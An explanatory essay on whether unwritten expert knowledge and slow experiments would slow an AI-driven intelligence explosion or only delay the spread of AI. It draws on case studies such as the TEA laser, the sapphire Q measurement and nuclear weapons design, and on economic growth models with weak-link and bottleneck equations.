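# Would tacit knowledge slow an intelligence explosion, or only delay the spread of AI?

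## Tacit knowledge, experiments and the three things they could slow

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. A surgeon has it, and so does an office manager who knows which supplier to ring when an order is late. AI systems learn largely from records (text, code, images, data), and the leading AI companies are now trying to hand AI research over to them. Tacit knowledge might limit how far and how fast that goes. The need for experiments might also limit it, since much of what scientists want to know isn't recorded anywhere until someone runs the trial.

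The question concerns an AI system that runs in a data centre and does AI research as well as the best human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many researchers such a system would be equivalent to. OpenAI can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and a model working on a research task for up to eight hours produces about half a million, which implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming an expert-level system costs no more to run than current ones. Yet none of these AI researchers could tell whether a new drug helps patients if no patient has taken it. They also might not be able to fix an unreliable machine in a factory they have never seen if the technician who understands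 its faults has written nothing down.

### Polanyi and Collins on unwritten knowledge

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he wrote that there are things we "know but cannot tell". For example, a cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, and may even have a wrong theory of it. According to Polanyi, she attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the many small muscular acts that make it up, so she knows those acts only through what they contribute. If she turned her full attention to them, she would be unable to keep riding.

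Polanyi thought the same was true of much expert judgement. A medical textbook lists the symptoms of a disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it to patients. Faces are also hard to put into words, and almost any description of one fits millions of people. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice, then recognised the man in a film of him walking.

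Polanyi's claim concerns only what the knower can say. He accepted that an outside observer might use a motion study to identify some of the cyclist's movements. Knowledge that nobody can state may therefore leave traces that another person or a machine can learn from. For example, software now recognises faces from photographs, though no programmer wrote out the rules for telling them apart.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who came to the subject by studying how physicists learned to build a new laser, divides what Polanyi called tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge could be written down, but somebody is keeping it secret or does not realise that the other person needs it, as when a friend passes on a cake recipe and forgets to mention that his oven runs cold. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies but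 cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by living there. The rules of a language are the usual example. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), by Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne, also uses the example of greetings. A salute is the same movement every time, but a greeting has to change with the company, and the wrong one can be taken as a joke or an insult.

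Most real skills mix all three. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how much variation in the finished bread is acceptable, which is collective knowledge. Collins also says that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, while collective knowledge will resist "as far as we can foresee". He adds that this is no prophecy, because some genius may yet find a scientific explanation of social life.

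Collins considers the cyclist's skill explicable. According to *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), his reason is that the physics of cycling can be written down, but riders cannot calculate fast enough to use it. If he is right, the limit is a human one, and a fast enough machine would escape it. The paper itself argues that some skill cannot be put into rules at all, however much computing power is available. Even if that is true, a machine might still acquire such skill by learning from examples, since it would not need the rules.

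### What a model could learn from text

A model trained on text can acquire relational knowledge as soon as somebody writes it down, but people may be slow to do so or have reasons not to. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Georgescu and Narayanamurti write that scientific papers report what worked and almost never the dead ends, which researchers and technicians pass on over lunch or a conference beer. Part of that knowledge is lost when a technician retires. Access to the written record is also limited. About 35 per cent of the publications in one large index are free to read, and publishers' known deals with AI companies bring the share available for training to a little under half. Georgescu and Narayanamurti want laboratories to record their failures, with AI help, but they admit that a laboratory or a firm often gains by keeping quiet about them.

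Collins and Thorne point out that a working practice usually spreads by word of mouth within a group before anyone explains it in print, and that an active science keeps producing new practices. A model trained on text will therefore tend to lag most in the fastest-moving parts of a field.

Records of what experts do can sometimes supply knowledge that the experts fail to put into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 short exchanges in which a schoolchild makes a mistake in mathematics, each with one reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. They asked the model to extract the steps in the experts' thinking, and compared the result with a three-step account that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. When GPT-4o then replied to 122 new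 mistakes, the extracted guidance raised its scores by 0.72 points on a ten-point scale, compared with no guidance, while the interview-based account raised them by 0.47. Human novices also benefited. They scored 0.84 points below the experts without guidance and 0.43 below with the interview-based account, and the model's guidance closed the gap.

The exchanges evidently mattered, because guidance that GPT-4o wrote without seeing them did no better than the experts' account. But GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, and the gain was mostly in warmth. The two guides did not differ reliably in how useful they made the novices' replies. The tutors also typed their replies, so a written record already existed, whereas a welder's hand movements leave none.

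Somatic knowledge is difficult to learn from text alone. A model trained on text can state the physics of balance, but learning to ride a bicycle takes practice with a body, real or simulated. Georgescu and Narayanamurti point to a journal that publishes films of laboratory procedures, which they think is useful where equipment is standard. They still expect that robots will have to practise at the bench, much as doctoral students do.

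The disagreement is about collective knowledge. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said no, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and recognised the style of a familiar kind of crank paper. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking in small groups that language models have no access to. They concede that a model might arrive at similar criteria from the statistics of what physicists write, and that a model with access to those conversations could learn more, though it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics.

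However, the rules of language are a standard example of collective knowledge, and models now follow them fluently after learning from text. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) also argues that these models can meet the conditions for tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies set out in 1990, though Davies himself thought neural networks could not. Text probably carries much of the collective knowledge of communities that write a lot, but little of what a few dozen specialists share mainly by talking.

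### Results that do not exist yet

Tacit knowledge and the need for experiments are constraints with different remedies, though discussions of AI and science often conflate them. Tacit knowledge is in somebody's head, so a company that wants it can hire the person, interview her, film her at work or log her decisions. Nobody has the result of an experiment that hasn't been run. To get it, a researcher can run the experiment, simulate it, or understand the subject well enough to predict the outcome instead.

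*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "serial experimentation" for the hardest version of this. Each result shapes the design of the next trial, so the trials have to run one after another. Ten such trials take five years if each lasts six months, or ten hours if each lasts an hour, however many researchers are available. Better researchers may need fewer trials, and simulation or robotic laboratories can shorten some of them, but the report leaves open how many fields this will work in.

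The two constraints do overlap in one way. Much of what a veteran knows about dead ends comes from old experiments that were never published. An AI without that knowledge can recover it by repeating the failed experiments, which is quick if each one takes a minute of computing but very slow if each takes a year in a clinic.

### Explosion and diffusion

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

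Good's argument depends on the premise that machine design is an intellectual activity. Someone who thinks designing AI also takes long trials, or a feel for the work that comes only with practice, can accept Good's definition and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would be fast. Speed is central to the modern usage. Chan and colleagues use the term to mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

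A software intelligence explosion is one in which the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count nearly everything except the hardware as software: the structure of the neural network, the training method, the data, and the tools and prompts around the finished model. The software route deserves separate attention because a company can use a better model for the next round of research almost at once, whereas better chips have to wait years for manufacturing and construction.

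Diffusion is the spread of a product into everyday use. Economists commonly distinguish it from invention, when somebody first makes a thing work, and innovation, when somebody turns it into a usable product. A new way of training models is an invention, a program that uses it to settle insurance claims is an innovation, and diffusion happens as thousands of insurers buy the program and reorganize their offices around it. An intelligence explosion would be a rapid series of inventions, which could in principle happen while most offices carried on as before. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, argue that each stage has its own speed limits.

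### Three claims

One claim is that tacit knowledge and slow experiments hold back AI's research on itself. Experienced researchers choose experiments partly by judgement they cannot fully explain, and experiments use computing power. Chan and colleagues also point to tasks that resist automation and training runs that can last three months or more. But they note that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work, and that an AI agent can test a software change and see the result quickly.

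Another claim is that the same constraints hold back AI's research in other fields. Chan and colleagues expect feedback in biology to be slower, noisier or more expensive than in AI research. They also say that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop found it self-evident that an AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks, while others thought it would first need expensive data from each new domain. Which view is right depends largely on sample efficiency, meaning how little data or practice a system needs to learn something new.

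The mildest claim is that the constraints delay only the use of AI. On this view, research goes ahead as fast as AI allows, and hospitals and firms catch up later, as people record what they know and AI systems learn how each workplace operates. Toner and colleagues point out that a lag between automation inside AI companies and effects outside them could give governments time to respond.

These claims are compatible if each is about a particular constraint in a particular field. A firm's unwritten way of handling late invoices may delay only the sale of AI to that firm, while in the same year the length of a drug trial slows medical research and the length of a training run slows AI research. The mildest claim, that only the spread of AI is delayed, would rule out the other two if it were applied to every field.

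Slowing an explosion is also different from preventing one. Eth and Davidson expect limits on computing power and training time to slow progress, but still find an explosion plausible, since better algorithms can make experiments and training runs more efficient. Suppose that AI software doubles in efficiency in twelve months, and that each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Any number of doublings would then fit within four years. A constraint that makes every doubling take twice as long stretches the four years to eight, but doesn't prevent the explosion. If instead no doubling can take less than three months, say because of the time a training run needs, every doubling from the sixth onwards takes three months. The acceleration then stops, although efficiency still grows sixteenfold each year.

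## The TEA laser and the atomic bomb: how unwritten skill slowed human R&D

The time one laboratory loses in trying to repeat another's work is a rough measure of how much is missing from the published account. Sociologists have followed several such attempts closely. The best known began in 1970, when a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, which became known as the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser. Higher pressure gives a more powerful beam, but an electric discharge through dense gas tends to collapse into a spark, and nobody else had got beyond about half an atmosphere.

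The equipment for a TEA laser cost between £500 and £2,000, a modest sum in physics, and most laser laboratories already owned much of it. Someone who had built one before could put together the simplest version in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how people who had never built one learned to do it. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had made a TEA laser or were trying to, five in universities and two run by the government. He interviewed the physicists there, and later those at the five North American laboratories where the technique came from.

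Nobody Collins spoke to had got a TEA laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was growing quickly. Every laboratory that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Collins mapped twelve transfers of the technique, and in four of them somebody went to work at another laboratory for a time. The teacher also needed first-hand experience. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

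### What the papers left out

Part of the gap was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to prove they have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Physicists tended to answer visitors' questions truthfully but volunteer nothing more. The British universities saw one another as competitors and hardly cooperated. Within Britain, they got most of their help from the government's defence laboratory, which was too far ahead to feel threatened.

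Other omissions were unintentional. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives the example of a large, heavy capacitor in the laser's circuit. A circuit diagram shows what the capacitor connects to, but not where it should stand. A physicist with only the diagram would naturally put it on the bench, which would make the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser would have seen the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

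People with a working laser often did not know which of its features mattered. One laboratory owed its success to an electrical property of its transformer that physicists then thought insignificant. A British group received the equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very exact, and found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group had one with electrodes made from lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that a conversation between the two British groups would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

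Collins admits that he chose a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so the physicists had not learned its craft as students, and the work was experimental, so the missing knowledge showed up in visible objects. Personal contact was also not the only possible way to learn to build the laser. The British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version. The literature also improved, and one later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. Even so, an American group trying to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

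### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University reported that sapphire had an exceptionally high quality factor, a measure of how long an object rings after it is struck. Designers of gravitational-wave detectors wanted such a material because mirrors with a higher quality factor add less noise to the signal. The Moscow group's figure was 400 million. Physicists at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to reproduce it, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

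*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the Glasgow group finally made the measurement. The experimenter hangs a small crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it vibrating and records how fast the vibration dies away. Energy can leak into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air, and every leak lowers the reading. In 1998 the Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow group then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high figure. The Glasgow group then tried twenty different suspensions in three weeks on a crystal the visitor had left behind. He later told them that this crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in June 1999 with another one, and after a week that included ninety hours in the laboratory, they measured a figure above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement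 at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what the visitor taught them was easy to state once they had seen it, such as using a short thread of fine Chinese silk instead of the piano wire they had used. Other parts were harder to put into words. The Russians had mentioned in a book that a film of grease on the thread was important, and had suggested pork fat, but there are no good words for how much. The visitor sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear, and only some people's skin turned out to be suitable.

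The visitor also halved the time the Glasgow group spent pumping air out of the chamber before each measurement, which had been two and a half hours. A poorer vacuum was good enough for finding out what worked, so he kept the best vacuum for the final run. Yet the group said they learned patience most of all. They had tended to believe a low figure if it came up several times in a morning, whereas he would go on for days, changing one small thing after another.

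Missing skill explains only part of the twenty years. The Moscow group did nothing to dispel the idea that it had special crystals grown for the military, and Western physicists knew too little about Russian laboratories to judge how far to trust them. Doubt slows this kind of work because people who suspect that a result is false give up sooner. Collins suggests that papers should report how many attempts a result took at first and how many it still takes, so that readers would know how long to persevere. An Australian group reported its own replication in July 1999 using tungsten wire, so a laboratory could evidently reproduce the result without copying the silk and the grease.

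### Could weapons designers' skill disappear?

A skill that passes only from person to person could be lost when people stop practising it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that this might happen to nuclear weapons design. Their evidence included interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

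The weapon designers had well-established physics to work from, and computer programs of up to a million lines. They said the programs were only approximations, and that knowing when to trust the results took judgement. Newcomers learned mostly by working alongside senior designers who criticised each proposal, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to put everything into a classified textbook and found he could not. One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if all design and testing stopped for two generations or so, the judgement might die out. A government that later wanted the weapons back would have the documents, but would partly have to reinvent them.

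Some of the interviewees were resisting a ban on nuclear tests at the time, and the claim that only testing keeps judgement sound helped their case. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this bias, so they also looked at what happened when other countries tried to build the bomb.

The Soviet Union had an unusually good written description of the American bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American laboratory at Los Alamos, gave to Soviet intelligence in 1945. Soviet physicists set out to copy the design and tested their bomb in 1949, so the copy took slightly longer than the original. Britain also had people with direct experience, since more than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos and helped write a manual from memory. The British copy still took five years. An early plan had put the staff of Britain's whole atomic research establishment at under 400, but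 by 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers. In both countries the difficulties were mainly in engineering and manufacture, where people could know what the finished object should be like without knowing how to make it.

These durations overstate how much missing skill slowed the projects. Both countries had to produce the nuclear material themselves. For the Soviet Union, devastated by the war, this took a massive effort, as Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The British project also struggled to get other parts of government to release skilled staff.

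The later programmes are the main evidence against a strong version of the argument. France took about five years and China about nine, apparently without designers who had worked on an earlier country's weapon. Writing in 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi found that all the overseas programmes up to then seemed to have succeeded at their first test, and they accept that this counts against the idea that the knowledge is purely local. They add that later designers could be confident the task was possible, that related industries can supply some of the skill, and that a less ambitious programme might need less of it. However, this evidence covers only countries that succeeded. Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad and still had not solved all its problems by its defeat in 1991. The history is better evidence that lacking practical skill makes a weapon harder to build than that it makes one impossible.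 The later programmes had to rebuild a good deal of that skill, and those that kept going for long enough mostly did so.

A smaller loss of skill occurred in the United States. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, examines the refurbishment of an ageing warhead. The work stopped for more than a year, partly because the responsible agency no longer knew how to make one classified material. According to Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, the auditors found that the agency had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the expert staff had left. Defense News later reported that the process had gone unused for about 25 years. Fuller records might have prevented much of the delay, so the agency's loss was partly of knowledge that people could have written down.

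American designers have had to work without full nuclear tests since the 1990s. The laboratories used supercomputers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion to recruit and train a new generation, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. The laboratories' senior managers still say confidence in the weapons rests on expert judgement. Substitute practice can therefore keep a profession going, although its judgement is hard to assess without a full test.

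### When a leading scientist dies

Case studies cannot show how much unwritten knowledge matters on average, because sociologists choose cases where it is easy to see. Sudden deaths offer a way to measure what researchers lose when a colleague is gone but all of the colleague's papers remain available. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly at 67 or younger while still active in research. It then followed their co-authors at American medical schools, a total of 5,267 pairs of scientist and co-author.

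The study compared each co-author of an eminent scientist who died unexpectedly with a similar researcher whose own eminent collaborator had not died. It matched them on career age, past output and the history of the collaboration. Because the deaths were unexpected, colleagues could not prepare for them. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output of papers fell by 5 to 8 per cent relative to the comparison group and did not recover.

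The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics to the star, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that they had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. Lost favours do not seem to explain the fall, because it was no larger for co-authors whose star was well connected to the main government funder.

The 5 to 8 per cent decline covers everything collaborators lose when a scientist dies, including her new ideas and her reading of drafts as well as her unwritten skill. Some details point away from bench skill as the cause. Closeness in subject mattered more than physical closeness, although hands-on techniques should pass most easily between people who work near each other. MIT News, reporting on an early version of the study, said that the decline began only several years after the death and that collaborations already under way did not suffer. But the study leaves out doctoral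 students and postdoctoral researchers, who have the most craft still to learn, so it could have missed a large loss of unwritten skill.

A star scientist's death can set back collaborators without setting back the field. *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (Organizations and Markets, 2015) summarizes a later paper by Azoulay and others, which found that after a star died, people who had never worked with the star published 8 per cent more in the star's field on average. Their additional papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited, and many of these people were new to the field. They evidently did this work without personal instruction from the star.

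### Copying a person and copying a model

In the laser and sapphire cases, much of the delay arose because a human expert can be in only one laboratory at a time, and teaching takes time away from research. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that his development programme had stopped for a full year because so many people wanted him to speak, and that he had travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement. The British defence laboratory became harder to approach as it received more enquiries.

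MacKenzie and Spinardi contrasted tacit knowledge with computer programs. They pointed out that copying a program is much easier than writing it, but that there is no reason to expect re-creating a tacit skill to be easier than creating it was. A trained AI model has features of both. Its skill is tacit in the sense that it lies in billions of numbers adjusted by training, which for the most part nobody can translate into instructions that a person could follow. But the numbers are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can make a copy with exactly the same abilities.

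If a model learned to measure sapphire as well as the visitor from Moscow, its owner could use it in every gravitational-wave laboratory on the same day, provided that each had suitable instruments and a person or robot to handle the thread. The copies would even have the useful habits that nobody had noticed, which people pick up only by working side by side. The skill would survive a gap of 25 years if someone kept the file and a machine that could run it.

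But copying a model doesn't give it a skill it lacks. The model has to learn the skill from records, experts or practice, and extra copies don't speed up practice when each trial depends on the last. At the Glasgow group's initial pace of roughly three hours a trial, a hundred trials in a row would take less than two weeks of continuous work. At a month a trial, closer to the pace of the cancer experiments that other laboratories have struggled to repeat, they would take more than eight years.

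Better records could reduce the number of trials, though it is unclear by how much. Georgescu and Narayanamurti propose training one model on what worked in a scientific field and another on the failures as well, then giving both the same test. A large difference between their scores would mean that a model trained on the published record still has a lot to rediscover.

A copied model would also face conditions the original had never seen. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a TEA laser that worked elsewhere, but could not get it to run and gave up. Chip makers face a similar problem when they move a process to a new factory. A copy of an expert model would know where to look for the fault but would still have to find it.

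Exact copying also works only for the same model. When a company trains a successor from scratch, the old model's weights do not carry over. The company can train the new model on records of what the old one did, but, like the laser builders, it has to make sure the records include everything that mattered. A company can spread a model's valuable skill through its own laboratories at once, but competition would still give it the same reasons the laser physicists had to keep the skill from everyone else.

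## Economic models of when a bottleneck slows growth and when it stops it

A lack of tacit knowledge delayed the laser builders by months and the sapphire measurement by years. These cases don't show whether similar delays in AI research would slow an intelligence explosion or prevent one, because that depends on how the delays change as AI improves. Most economic models of this question build on an equation that Charles Jones, a growth economist now at Stanford, published in 1995.

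### Ideas that get harder to find

Jones's equation relates the speed of technical progress to the number of researchers and to the technology they already have. In the notation of Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, it is:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In models of AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when the same result takes half as much computing power. Ȧ is how much A grows per unit of time, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β is above zero and represents how ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones.

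Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β), which falls as A rises if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones explained steady past growth by adding that better technology had supported a larger population, and so more researchers.

With AI, better algorithms can supply the additional researchers directly. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, K. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L equals K · A. Putting this into the equation gives:

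Ȧ = δ · K^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Without any more chips or people, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the exponent on A is then above 1, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the return to research, meaning the percentage gain in efficiency from one per cent more cumulative research effort. Acceleration therefore requires a return above 1. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 41 per cent, so each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

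*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition: growth accelerates if a one per cent rise in A raises Ȧ by more than one per cent, counting every route by which A affects Ȧ, including through more capable AI. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect of existing technology on new discoveries is far too weak to meet this condition alone. Acceleration therefore depends on how much AI adds, and the paper's rough calibration suggests that it does not yet add enough.

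Tacit knowledge could affect several terms in the equation, with different results. Suppose AI researchers waste half their time because nobody has told them how a laboratory's equipment behaves. That halves δ, and all progress takes twice as long. But progress still accelerates, because the condition for acceleration, that λ exceeds β, doesn't involve δ. Unrecorded dead ends might do more harm, because many AI researchers working in parallel could repeat the same failures, which would lower λ. If later advances depended more and more on skills missing from the record, β would be higher. Either change could make progress slow down instead of accelerating.

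The equation also treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord makes the related point that models in which A is efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of labour, with no gain in intelligence, and so may understate what AI companies could achieve by also making their systems smarter.

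### Tasks that only people can do

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as a continuation of automation, in which machines take over one task after another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build on that model. A simple version of their formula for total output, Y, is:

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + … + Yₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y₁ to Yₙ are the amounts of each task that people or machines perform, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and every task is essential. For example, when σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula for two tasks becomes 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. If people perform two units of each task, total output is 1. If a machine then performs an unlimited amount of the first task, output rises to 2 and stays there until somebody improves the second.

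Aghion, Jones and Jones concluded that such bottlenecks might limit AI's effect on growth, but that growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the essential tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, although its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

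Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines could perform an unlimited amount of some tasks while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy, so unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5. They put all the cognitive work that a person could do remotely at a third of the economy. Unlimited cognitive work of this kind would raise output by half at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than a fifth at 0.3, the value they prefer. At 0.75, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on the elasticity, which is hard to measure. The calculation also leaves out what displaced workers could produce by moving to the remaining tasks.

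Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually take over every task. If they do, growth explodes. Suppose instead that machines can never do 5 per cent of tasks but become infinitely productive at the rest. By the same formula, output rises about 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 per cent a year. In an intermediate case, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and growth may or may not explode.

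In this model, tacit knowledge is one reason a task stays with people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably keep doing for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building. Much of the skill in both is unwritten. Such tasks are permanent weak links only if no machine ever learns them, and temporary ones if AI systems learn the skills late, from recordings or practice.

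### How long might the weak links last?

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks in the past. They had ChatGPT's research tool list important tasks in several industries and estimate how automated each one was at various dates. Combined with official data on output and wages, the estimates imply that in the private business sector, machines have been getting better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and the result depends heavily on it. When they halve the estimated pace of automation, the minimum gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

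They then simulated two scenarios for the future. In both, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, US growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only about 2.5 per cent by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In newer simulations that Jones presented in May 2026, both scenarios unfold slightly faster.

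Jones and Tonetti ran the historical scenario twice, once assuming that machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks and once assuming that they eventually do all of them. The first run ends in near stagnation and the second in an explosion, yet their growth paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years. If the model is right, modest growth in the coming decades would be poor evidence that a bottleneck is permanent.

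Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. One of his examples is research, where computers can invert matrices extremely fast but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. His simulations, however, assume that a single process automates the production of both goods and ideas. If AI companies automate their own research much sooner than other firms automate their work, projections for the whole economy are a poor guide to the pace of progress inside an AI laboratory.

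### Human-only tasks inside an AI laboratory

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research alone, with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of chips that run AI researchers. AI can improve in what Tadepalli calls capability, by becoming able to do more of the tasks, or in efficiency, by doing more work per chip on the tasks it can already do.

If AI can do a share α of research tasks, the tasks that only humans can do limit research effort to (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers would achieve alone, even with unlimited AI labour. At an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, this ceiling is 100 times if AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and 10,000 times if it can do 99 per cent. These ceilings are much higher than in Jones and Tonetti's examples, partly because the human researchers all move to the tasks that AI cannot do. At an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling with 90 per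 cent of tasks automated is only about 27 times.

An explosion in this model requires both AI's capability and its efficiency to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, research effort approaches the ceiling but stays below it. If AI only learns new tasks, the total supply of AI labour does not grow, and the same chips have to cover more and more work. AI never has to do every task, however, because the ceiling rises fast enough as long as the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough.

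The skills of experienced AI researchers would therefore prevent an explosion only if they stopped the share of research tasks that need humans from shrinking, or made it shrink too slowly. Tadepalli assumes that each one per cent improvement in AI technology removes a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks. That assumption might fail if the last tasks depended most on unwritten judgement. Even if humans always had to do one per cent of the tasks, research effort could grow 10,000-fold at an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, so a permanent bottleneck could take effect only after a very large acceleration.

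### Many researchers and few experiments

Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. A common way to include it is to treat labour and experiments as two inputs to research, combined in the same way as the tasks above. With equal weights, research effort R is:

R = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is AI labour, E is the number of experiments, and ρ is again (σ − 1)/σ, where σ now measures how easily labour replaces experiments. Economists call this a constant-elasticity function because σ doesn't change with the amount of either input.

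Suppose L and E both start at 1, so that R is also 1, and AI labour then grows 100-fold while the number of experiments stays fixed. If the elasticity is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of L times E, and research effort rises 10-fold. If the elasticity is 0.7, research effort rises only about 3.7-fold. Another 100-fold increase in labour would raise it to 4.8, and further increases could not raise it much above 5. Doubling the number of experiments after the first 100-fold increase in labour would instead raise it to about 6.8.

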